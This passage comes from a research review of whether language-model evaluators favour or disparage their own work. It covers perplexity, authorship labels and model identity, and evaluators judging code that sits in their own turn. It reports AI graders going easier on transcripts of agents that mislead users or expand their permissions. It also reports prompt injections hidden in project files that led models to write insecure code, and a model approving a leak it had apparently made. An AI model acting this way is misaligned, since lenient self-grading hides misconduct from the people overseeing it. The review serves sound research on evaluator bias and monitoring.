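Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. If people's scores capture only some of the difference in quality between a strong model and a weak one, the equation attributes the rest to γ. Strong models then appear to overrate their own work and weak ones to underrate it. The signs of γ stayed the same when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with other models' ratings, so noise in the human ratings is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

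The evidence for real underrating is strongest on faithfulness, which means adding nothing that the source text doesn't support. People saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between the nine models, but the Llama models gave low scores, especially to their own work. Llama 3 8B's bias was much more negative on faithfulness than on the other qualities.

Most of the nine models also favoured themselves less on summaries than on open-ended questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen these older summary datasets in training, with text by a human or a stronger model marked as better, which would have offset their natural self-preference. This is the "human text chosen, AI text rejected" route. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because they had no access to the training data.

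### Whether the sign holds

Models have overrated their own unlabelled work in some tests and underrated it in others, whereas they should underrate it on most tasks if preference training had taught them that it is worse. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B overrated its own answers to factual questions by 23.3 points and its own code by 9.0, but underrated its answers to open-ended requests by 15.1. Llama 3.1 8B's bias changed direction even on the same kind of request, from +6.8 points with substituted answers to −6.0 with equal-quality pairs. Gemma 2 9B overrated its answers to open-ended requests by 22.9 points and underrated its answers to factual questions by 5.9.

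Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own work, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own. These results came from different measures, and nobody has applied the same measure to both models, so the difference might be due to the measures or to a change in Anthropic's training between the two versions.

Weaker models seem to underrate themselves on some tasks. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about long passages and had them judge one another's answers and reasons. DeepSeek-V3 picked itself as the winner in 73% of its comparisons when it had won 66%, while weaker models picked themselves less often than they had won. Guessing can't explain this, because it would pull every model's estimate towards 50%. The weaker models may have favoured the stronger models' answers because the reasons were more persuasive,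 even when the answers were wrong.

Self-preference also seems to depend on how subjective the task is. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference when four models revised text to meet instructions that a program could check. Chae and colleagues conclude from several of these studies that most reported self-preference may come from measurement problems, and that researchers still disagree about the cause of the rest.

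### Perplexity and familiar text

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) argues that evaluators prefer their own work because they favour low-perplexity (more predictable) text, and their own is usually the most predictable to them.

Wataoka and colleagues drew on a public set of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the rival's. The researchers take the 52-point difference as GPT-4's self-preference.

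An unbiased evaluator can produce a gap almost as large. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people choose the better answer 90% of the time. They will prefer the rival's answer 18 times, nine times correctly and nine times by mistake. A perfect evaluator will agree with half of those 18 choices and with 81 of the 82 choices in GPT-4's favour (99%), which is a gap of 49 points.

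The perplexity result doesn't depend on that measure. GPT-4's perplexities were unavailable, so Wataoka and colleagues used six open models. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the model and people chose the first answer. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and to about the same extent whether or not one of the answers was their own. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable answers more than people did.

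A preference for predictable text would explain why training Llama and Qwen on the same conversations reduced their bias, since models that learn to write alike should predict each other's text about as well as their own. It could also explain self-preference in base models, which have had no preference training.

A preference for low perplexity explains underrating less well than overrating. All six models gave their own answers the lowest average perplexity, so by this explanation none of them should have underrated its own work. Yet three of the eight models in the main experiment did. One of them, oasst-pythia-12b, also strongly preferred low-perplexity answers, so something else must have outweighed that preference.

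Wataoka and colleagues propose that evaluators prefer text with lower perplexity. They didn't test a model trained away from its own earlier style, but suppose a model's own stories have a perplexity of 6 for that model and human stories have 20. Suppose also that after training with the human stories chosen and its own rejected, its old stories have a perplexity of 12, human stories 10, and its new stories 6. On their account, the model should now rank human stories above its old ones, but still rank its new stories highest.

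Even the first half of that prediction may fail in practice. In the earlier DPO example, the loss fell sharply although training lowered the rejected text's log-probability by just 10. For a text of 400 tokens, that multiplies perplexity by exp(10/400), an increase of only 2.5%. A model could therefore learn to rank the training pairs correctly while still assigning text in its old style almost the same perplexity as before.

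### Disguising who wrote the answer

If evaluators favour answers that sound like their own, giving both answers the same style should reduce the bias. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style. A shared humorous style reduced the bias of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by less, from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

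Mahbub and Feng made a much smaller change, replacing two words in the evaluator's own answer with synonyms. They looked at cases where the evaluator's answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and separately asked the evaluators which answer was their own. These are the results for four of the nine models they tested.

| Evaluator | Picks the rival's correct answer: original | With two synonyms | Identifies its own answer: original | With two synonyms |
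|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Thirty annotators compared 500 answers with versions that used synonyms and found no difference in quality. The synonyms affected evaluators much less when they judged other models' answers than when they judged their own.

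Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but the table gives this limited support. Mistral improved most, even though it rarely identified its own answer before the change and its recognition fell by only 1.2 points. A synonym the model wouldn't have chosen also makes the text less predictable, so the perplexity account predicts the same improvement. Recognition and self-preference had a correlation of 0.63 across their main models, but a model that has to guess which answer it wrote may well choose the one it judges correct.

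To disguise authorship more thoroughly, Mahbub and Feng had the evaluator paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the evaluator's style. The evaluator then favoured its own wrong answer more often than before. With no difference in style left, it seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with.

To separate the effect of style from that of agreement, they then paired each model's answer with the other model's reasoning. The three stronger evaluators became more willing to accept the rival's correct answer when it came with their own reasoning. The weaker ones became less accurate, because the rival's reasoning made their own wrong answer more convincing.

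## What changes when an evaluator is told or shown that the work is its own

Without labels, evaluators overrate their own work in some tests and underrate it in others. Telling an evaluator that the work is its own has a more consistent effect, usually raising the score slightly. The rise can be much larger when the work appears in the evaluator's own part of the conversation, and in tests on code, faulty work gained the most. If models had learned to undervalue their own output, telling them the work is theirs should lower the score instead, and a few results do point that way.

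### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae and colleagues removed prose style from their measurement of self-preference by having models choose story ideas instead of writing stories. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. They asked each model 30 times to pick the 20 most useful sentences for a single story, which produced 300 sets.

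The sets didn't show the model's own prose style, but they reflected its preferences. A simple classifier that compared each set with the sets most similar to it identified the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

The same ten models then rated every set blind, three times each, on four scales from 1 to 7. The scales were originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the ideas depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79. Qwen3.6-35B did the reverse, with 3.75 for its own and 4.65 for the rest. But nearly every evaluator rated Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi may simply have been right about them. To allow for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the equation:

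score = β₀ + β_S × [own set] + judge + selector + set + error

The judge, selector and set terms account for how generous the evaluator is, how good the selecting model's sets generally are, and how good this particular set is. That leaves β_S as the extra score an evaluator gives its own work.

The self-preference coefficient β_S for the average of the four scales was +0.18 with all ten evaluators, but +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, so they hardly distinguished good sets from bad ones, and poor judgement of this kind can be mistaken for self-preference.

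Among the remaining eight evaluators, the only effect left was on originality, where they rated their own sets 0.13 lower. This is the experiment's only sign of blind self-disparagement, and the evidence for it is weak. The equation assumes that β_S is the same for every evaluator. When Chae and colleagues let it vary, using all ten evaluators, the 95% confidence interval for originality ran from −0.41 to +0.12, which includes zero. β_S also differed widely between evaluators in that analysis, with a standard deviation of 0.41 on the average score, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each evaluator rated its own work without bias.

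Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the idea that evaluators favour familiar text, since each model's choices should have been familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the perplexity account concerns how predictable the wording is, and here all the wording came from the same pool of sentences. If self-preference disappears when a model's own wording is removed, that is consistent with the perplexity account.

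### The same work labelled "your own"

Only the label changed in the second experiment, so perplexity can't explain its results. For each evaluator, Chae and colleagues chose 40 pairs of sets, with one set by the evaluator and one by another model. The evaluator had given the two sets in each pair blind averages within 0.25 of each other. It then rated each set separately, once with a note that this was "your own selection" and once with a note attributing it to "another language model". Each note was true for one set in the pair and false for the other, and neither named a model.

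| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled as another language model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the evaluator's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label made a difference of more than 0.4, and the true source made almost none. The equation for this experiment separates the two:

score = β₀ + β_L × [labelled own] + β_A × [really own] + β_LA × [both] + judge + set + error

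Chae and colleagues estimated a label effect (β_L) of +0.43, an authorship effect (β_A) of +0.02 and an interaction (β_LA) of −0.01. Only β_L was statistically significant. A false "your own" label adds 0.43 to the 4.48 for another model's truthfully labeled set, giving 4.91. If the set really is the evaluator's own, the other two terms add another 0.01. The near-zero β_A mostly confirms that the pairs were well matched, and isn't separate evidence that evaluators are indifferent to their own work.

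The label effect was +0.29 for coherence, +0.32 for tellability, +0.53 for originality and +0.57 for dimensionality. The label may have affected coherence scores least because an evaluator can check whether the ideas contradict each other, while judging dimensionality depends more on impression.

All ten evaluators scored sets higher under the label "your own" than under "another language model", but they differed in how each label changed their scores relative to the blind scores, as the table shows.

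| Evaluator | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
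| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Averaged over the ten, the "your own" label raises scores by 0.15 and the "another language model" label lowers them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the effect is a penalty on work labelled as another model's. This split is less certain than the total because only the labelled prompts said that the model had chosen the ideas as the most useful for a story, and that remark could have changed scores by itself.

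The experiment can't separate two possible causes of the penalty. Evaluators may mark down any work that isn't their own, or they may mark down work by a language model, as they do when the alternative is a human label. The phrase "another language model" indicates both a different author and AI, while "your own selection" doesn't mention AI. A third label attributing the set to a person would help separate the causes. If it lowered scores as much as "another language model" did, that would suggest a penalty on others' work in general, whereas unchanged or higher scores would suggest a penalty on AI work.

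Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models and then rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. The drop in feasibility may follow from the rise in novelty, since a plan that seems more novel could also seem harder to carry out.

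### Smaller shifts for code and agents' actions

Khullar and colleagues seem to disagree with this result, concluding that stating authorship in words has little effect. They asked evaluators to rate the security risk of flawed code from 0 to 10. They told the evaluator that it had written the code, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each evaluator's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other across the three conditions.

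The two experiments found label effects of similar size. Chae and colleagues found a shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale, which is 7% of the scale's range of 6. Khullar and colleagues found a shift of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, which is 5% of the range. The experiments differ more in what the label effect is compared with. Khullar and colleagues compared it with the much larger effect of moving the code into the evaluator's own turn.

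Anthropic has measured the same kind of leniency in its own models because it uses Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models in safety tests, and a reviewer that was lenient toward Claude could hide misconduct. In a test described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic gave graders transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or expanding its own permissions. The prompt attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model. In fact, a small Claude model that was not one of the graders had produced every transcript, so no grader was judging its own work.

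Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was less than 0.1 and not statistically significant. The bias returned in Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to show it clearly, at 0.1 points. Neither card links these changes between versions to any particular part of training.

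| Source | Work judged | Change in score when the label says "own" and not "another model's" | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Sets of story ideas | +0.43 (1 to 7) | 7% |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals | +0.20 (1 to 10) | 2% |
| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure code | Usually under 0.5 either way (0 to 10) | Under 5% |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Agents' misconduct | +0.1 (ten-point scale) | About 1% |

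The effect is largest on the most subjective task, as it was for human and AI labels on stories and factual answers. When an agent misleads its user, an evaluator can point to what the agent did, so there is less room to excuse it because of the label.

### Reputation or identity

Anthropic's test names Claude, which makes leniency hard to interpret. A grader might be lenient because it is Claude itself or because it has learned that Claude is good.

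*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the name attached to a text can affect a model's judgment of it. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words on each of ten topics. All three models then picked the best post on each topic, with the posts labelled with their true authors, with false ones or not at all.

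| How often each evaluator chose its own posts | No names | True names | False names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as "Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as "Gemini") |

Gemini chose its own posts nearly half the time, but much less often once it saw its own name on them. Saraf and colleagues call this "self-deprecation", but the other two evaluators chose Gemini's posts even less often under true names. ChatGPT chose them 1.3% of the time and Claude never did. Self-deprecation in Gemini would not explain those choices. A shared belief that Gemini writes worse than Claude, perhaps picked up from online comparisons of chatbots, explains all three evaluators' results.

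The evidence is thin, with only ten topics and no significance tests. The figures also don't support Saraf and colleagues' claim that, in one false-name condition, evaluators favoured the posts they believed to be their own. In that condition, Gemini's posts carried Claude's name and Claude's carried ChatGPT's, and Claude chose the posts labelled "ChatGPT" 54% of the time. The scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved by at most 12 percentage points, while the choice of the best post moved by up to 50.

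It is also unclear whether Gemini connected the name "Gemini" with itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that some models don't reliably identify themselves when reached through the API, which most researchers use. When asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0.

Lehr and colleagues used this confusion in an experiment. They had a model assign one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, to each word in a list of good and bad words. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o strongly paired its own name with the good words and Gemini's with the bad ones. Through the programming interface it showed no preference, favouring GPT in 53% of its answers, where an even split would be 50%. That figure rose to 94% when a line in its instructions identified it as ChatGPT. When the line identified it as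 Gemini instead, the figure fell to 0.2%, meaning it gave Gemini nearly all the good words.

The preference appeared even with the name of an invented model, "Kingo", which can't have had a reputation. Mentioning a name was not enough to cause it, because telling the evaluator "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT.

A model told that it is Gemini may only be role-playing. Lehr and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which barely reduced the effect. The model could still be role-playing, for example as a loyal employee who believes they are being fair. The distinction hardly matters when the model is used as an evaluator, because its scores change either way.

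Matching names to words is a long way from grading work, so Lehr and colleagues also had models rate job candidates who had praised one chatbot, and products built on one. These ratings make it possible to separate reputation from identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale:

| Gemini 2.0 Flash's rating | Chatbot built on Gemini | Chatbot built on Claude |
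|---|---|---|
| Told that it is Gemini | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Told that it is Claude | 3.72 | 4.09 |

In the top row, Gemini rates its own product 0.14 below Claude's, and the gap grows to 0.38 when Gemini identifies as Claude. The average gap, 0.26, is Claude's advantage regardless of which model the evaluator identifies as, so it measures something like reputation. Identity moves the gap by 0.12 in either direction, always in favour of the supposed self. The top row therefore looks like self-disparagement even though Gemini rates its own product somewhat better, relative to Claude's, when it identifies as Gemini. The same could be true of the blog posts, although the model version and the task were different.

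GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the option linked to their supposed identity in 20 of the 24 comparisons of this kind. The gaps were small, often under a quarter of a point out of seven. Lehr and colleagues found hardly any modesty in the models, though they had thought that training models to be polite, along with the models' tendency to flatter users, might make them modest about themselves.

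Anthropic's results also suggest that the bias comes partly from the evaluator identifying as Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's most when its instructions reminded it that it was Claude, and an effect of Claude's good reputation alone wouldn't depend on that reminder. Models from other companies could grade the same transcripts as a check. If they were equally lenient towards the name "Claude", the leniency would reflect Claude's reputation instead.

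### Work in the evaluator's own turn

The largest effects came when nobody told the evaluator who had written the work. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems, each of which came with tests that showed whether a patch worked. The model then rated the correctness of its own patch in one of three settings. In the baseline, the user pasted the patch into a new conversation. In the second setting, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply. In the third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

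The AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, was 0.99 in the fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was the previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. Given one working and one failing patch, the model therefore ranked the failing one higher about 1% of the time in the first case and 11% in the last.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. General leniency could not have caused this, since adding two points to every rating would leave the order of the patches, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The model's limited ability doesn't explain the drop either, because the same model could tell the patches apart in a fresh conversation.

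Position in the conversation was not enough to produce the full effect. When a model rated another model's patches placed in its own turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The plotted ratings come from GPT-5 judging its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 judging GPT-5's, so this comparison also changes the evaluator. But Khullar and colleagues tested many other pairings of author and evaluator, and the shifts were generally largest where the two were the same model. The bias seems to require that the evaluator wrote the text and that the text appears in the evaluator's own turn.

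A developer who tests an evaluator on a fixed collection of other models' work could therefore miss its leniency toward its own. In one experiment, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in a project's files that led models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that followed those instructions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that it was their own. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 after it had apparently leaked the document. Such reversals were rare, but those in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. More reasoning before the verdict did not consistently help.

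It is unclear why an implied author should matter so much more than a stated one. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to stand by what they have already committed to. Pretraining could teach a model to imitate this, because people in ordinary text seldom propose a solution and then call it broken. This is only a guess, but if it is right, preference training isn't needed to explain the bias. Deference to the user would predict the opposite shift.

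### Results that look like self-disparagement

Khullar and colleagues also report the strongest evidence of the opposite effect, in which evaluators judge work more harshly when it is presented as their own. They asked ten models to rate the harmfulness of essays on ethical dilemmas that the models had not written, first without attribution and then presented as the evaluator's own. Seven of the ten gave higher average harm ratings when the essays were presented as their own, with increases ranging from 0.15 points out of 10 for GPT-5-mini to 2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average rating fell by 0.74 points.

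A shift of 2.42 points is much larger than any of the label effects. Khullar and colleagues also report that individual ratings shifted more often in the evaluator's own favour than against it, so a few very harsh ratings may have pulled some of the averages down. Still, a result found in seven of ten models is hard to dismiss. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots not to write harmful things, so a model that finds a harmful essay under its own name may judge it by that stricter standard. It would then be condemning its supposed misconduct, not rating its work as generally poor. When models judged the harmfulness of stories they had actually written, their ratings tended to shift in their own favour.

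Llama 4 Maverick was the only evaluator that gave significantly lower scores when the work was labeled "your own selection", but it lowered them twice as much when the label was "another language model". It was also one of the two evaluators that barely distinguished good sets from bad, so its results are weak evidence of bias against its own work.

If an evaluator generally believed that its own work was worse, it should give lower scores whenever it learns that the work is its own. Chae and colleagues' labels test this best, because they name no company and the evaluator sees the same work each time. Eight of the ten models raised their scores. Anthropic's transcripts and Lehr and colleagues' false identities give similar results on different tasks, and Khullar and colleagues' code experiments do so when the conversation only implies ownership. Gemini's treatment of its own blog posts is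 weak evidence for either side, since reputation explains it.

These results are not evidence against evaluators believing that AI work is worse than human work, because all the labels in these experiments referred to AI systems. Suppose an evaluator adds 0.5 to work labelled as a person's, adds 0.15 to work labelled as its own and subtracts 0.28 from work labelled as another language model's. It would reproduce the average result for the story ideas and appear to favour itself, but it would still score work labelled as its own 0.35 lower than the same work labelled as a person's.

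## Experiments that change the training

To show that training causes a bias, researchers have to change the training and test the model again, or compare checkpoints (versions of a model saved before and after a training stage). These experiments show that training can shift a model's preference toward either human or AI text, sometimes as a side effect. They provide only indirect evidence on preference training and bias about AI-written work, because in none of them did researchers give a model preference training and then have it grade work labelled as AI-written.

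### Search models trained on human or AI text

The cleanest experiment on training data comes from research on search engines. Xion and Nejdl took four retrievers that had not yet learned from examples of relevant passages and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on questions paired with human-written passages and the other on the same questions paired with Llama 2's rewrites of those passages. Each copy then searched a collection containing both versions of every passage.

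In the question set NQ320K, each question has one correct passage, so Xion and Nejdl could compare how often its human version and its AI version came first in the results. Their measure is the difference between the two rates as a percentage of their average. After training on human text, a retriever called Contriever ranked the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the AI version first for 14.6%. The difference is 27.1 and the average is 28.15, which gives about +96. The scale runs from −200, if only AI versions ever come first, to +200, if only human versions do. (The printed formula divides by the sum of the two rates, which would halve every score, but the printed scores fit the average.)

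| Retriever, tested on NQ320K | Before fine-tuning | After training on human passages | After training on AI passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +17.7 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | +51.0 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −95.6 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | −91.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

On SciFact, a smaller set of scientific claims, three of the four retrievers favoured AI text even after training on human passages. But for all four retrievers on both datasets, the copy trained on AI passages leaned further towards AI text than the copy trained on human passages, by 7 to 146 points.

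The loss used to train both copies raises the correct passage's score above the scores of other passages from the same collection, so each comparison contained only human text or only AI text. A fixed bonus for human authorship would cancel out, as it does in ordinary RLHF, yet the preference shifted. Perhaps each retriever learned to match questions to passages in one style and does this less well in the other. It may also have memorized some passages, since the training pairs seem to come from the same documents that it later searched.

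Training a retriever on human-written text doesn't guarantee that it will prefer human text either. After Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, a large human-written collection often used to train retrievers, its score on NQ320K went from +17.7 (favoring human text) to −22.6 (favoring AI text).

These retrievers were given no author labels and had no preference training. The results make it more plausible that an evaluator could pick up a preference from the style of its training text, even if no rater disliked AI.

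### A reward model trained to prefer AI text

Lee and colleagues did change preference training itself, though in the opposite direction from self-disparagement. They wanted a detector of AI text, so they continued training a small reward model on pairs in which ChatGPT's answer was chosen and a person's answer to the same question was rejected. Their loss has two parts:

loss = −log σ( r(AI answer) − r(human answer) ) + λ × (change in scores on the original preference data)

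The first part of the training objective is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is meant to preserve what the model learned from earlier raters. In a further step, Llama 3 70B rephrased half of each human answer, and the reward model was then trained to rank these mixtures between the AI and human versions.

| Training of the reward model | Chance that a GPT-4 text outscores a human one |
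|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 79.0% |
| AI answers chosen over human ones | 90.5% |
| With the penalty for forgetting | 95.5% |
| With the half-rephrased answers as well | 97.9% |

The percentages are AUROC scores averaged over biomedical texts, news and stories. The untrained figure is lower than the 93% for stories alone, mostly because the reward model separated biomedical texts less well.

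The test texts were the same throughout, so better writing can't explain the rise from 79% to 98%. The effect also extended beyond ChatGPT's texts to those by Claude 3 Opus, which outscored human ones 98.6% of the time after the full training, although the training pairs contained no Claude text.

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers should produce an equally strong origin effect against AI text, because the loss treats the two sides alike. Dai and colleagues' detector learned to prefer human text to a machine's revisions, which suggests that the swap would work. But both experiments deliberately trained the preference, using pairs that ordinary RLHF doesn't include. They also measured scores computed from the model, and a chatbot that writes out a grade might behave differently.

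### Training a model to recognise its own work

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* is the best-known attempt to change self-preference by training. It tested whether evaluators favour their own work because they recognise it. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 two summaries of a news article, one of them its own, and trained it to pick the one it had written. They then asked it which summary it preferred. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, or to always answer "1".

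The table gives results for copies trained and tested on CNN articles. Each score is the model's average confidence in its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | "Which did you write?" | "Which do you prefer?" |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
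| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training a model for self-recognition more than doubled its preference for its own summaries. The effect also appeared on a different set of news articles, XSUM, where the preference rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The researchers point out that the control copies fit the same pattern, with high preference whenever recognition was high.

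The link between recognition and preference may have a less interesting explanation. The recognition and preference questions came in nearly identical prompts, with the same article, the same pair of summaries and the same request to answer only "1" or "2". A model trained heavily on one question may give the same answer to the other. This seems to have happened in the length control, where GPT-3.5 apparently kept picking the longer summary whatever the question was. Its own summaries were presumably the shorter ones. On this reading, the experiment shows that training on one question can change answers to another, but not that recognition causes preference.

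The researchers ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning had made the model's summaries easier to recognise by improving them, since evaluators slightly preferred the original model's summaries to the fine-tuned model's. Fine-tuning improved recognition less reliably in Llama 2 than in GPT-3.5. Without training, Llama 2's recognition score was 0.51 on both XSUM and CNN. After training on 500 articles from one dataset, its score on that dataset fell to 0.45 for XSUM and rose to 0.59 for CNN.

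Later work has mostly disputed the size of the original bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* considers much of capable models' self-preference legitimate, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* concludes that 44% of the experiments it re-examined should show no bias or a negative one. However, Mahbub and Feng's correlation between recognition and self-preference fits the recognition hypothesis. Chae and colleagues also see their label experiment as broadly consistent with it, although a label gives the evaluator information it may not be able to infer from the text.

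If recognition does matter, it probably comes from post-training. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), the chat model could recognise its own text, while the base model could barely tell its text from a person's. The base model's answers varied with text length, but it picked shorter texts as its own when its own were longer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tracked an indirect sign of self-recognition through the training of OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish checkpoints from each stage. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next word. The base model's entropy was no lower on its own text than on text by other models. After instruction tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. DPO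 extended the difference to text in the user's part and to text outside any chat format. A final stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks with checkable answers, widened the difference in all three settings.

The result after instruction tuning resembles self-attribution bias, which in Khullar and colleagues' code experiments also seemed to require the model's own text in the model's own turn. If confidence in the next word is related to approval, which Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test, instruction tuning would be a likelier source of that bias than preference training. DPO would then be a candidate cause of self-preference for work that a user pastes in.

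A search for studies that track self-preference itself from base model to post-trained model found only the figures from Chen and colleagues. In those figures, a change in bias is hard to separate from a change in the ability to judge.

### Judges and the models they taught

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one and use the existing model to grade the new one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the grades unfair. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged head-to-head comparisons between the newly trained models.

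Li and colleagues compared the win rate each student received from its own teacher with the win rate it received from the rival's teacher. Their score is the percentage by which the own teacher's figure exceeds the average of the two, averaged over both students. Suppose two evenly matched students each get a 60% win rate from their own teacher and 40% from the rival's. The average for each is 50%, and 60 is 20% more than 50, so the score is 20%.

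| Pair of teachers | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high scores involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that Gemini doesn't share. This would fit Żatuchin's finding that models tend to agree about which AI text is attractive.

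Given two answers, the teachers picked out their own student's only 30% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator can therefore favour a style without recognising where it comes from, which counts against recognition as a general explanation of self-preference. Style does seem to matter, because the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, in a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini as judge.

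Li and colleagues also tried DPO. They first trained the students on human-written answers, then had each teacher (GPT-4o or Gemini) choose between pairs of responses, and trained each student on its teacher's choices. The score was 5.2%, down from 23.6% when students were trained directly on their teacher's writing. The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model memorise less than direct imitation does. Another reason may be that the DPO students learned only which responses their teacher chose, while the others learned to copy its prose.

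These experiments change the training of the model being judged but leave the judges unchanged, so the results can't show what caused the judges' preferences.

### Comparing models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. The study was about geopolitics, but its method would also work for author labels. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's stray aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' names, as other researchers swap "human" and "AI". They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually changed to the other country, as it should.

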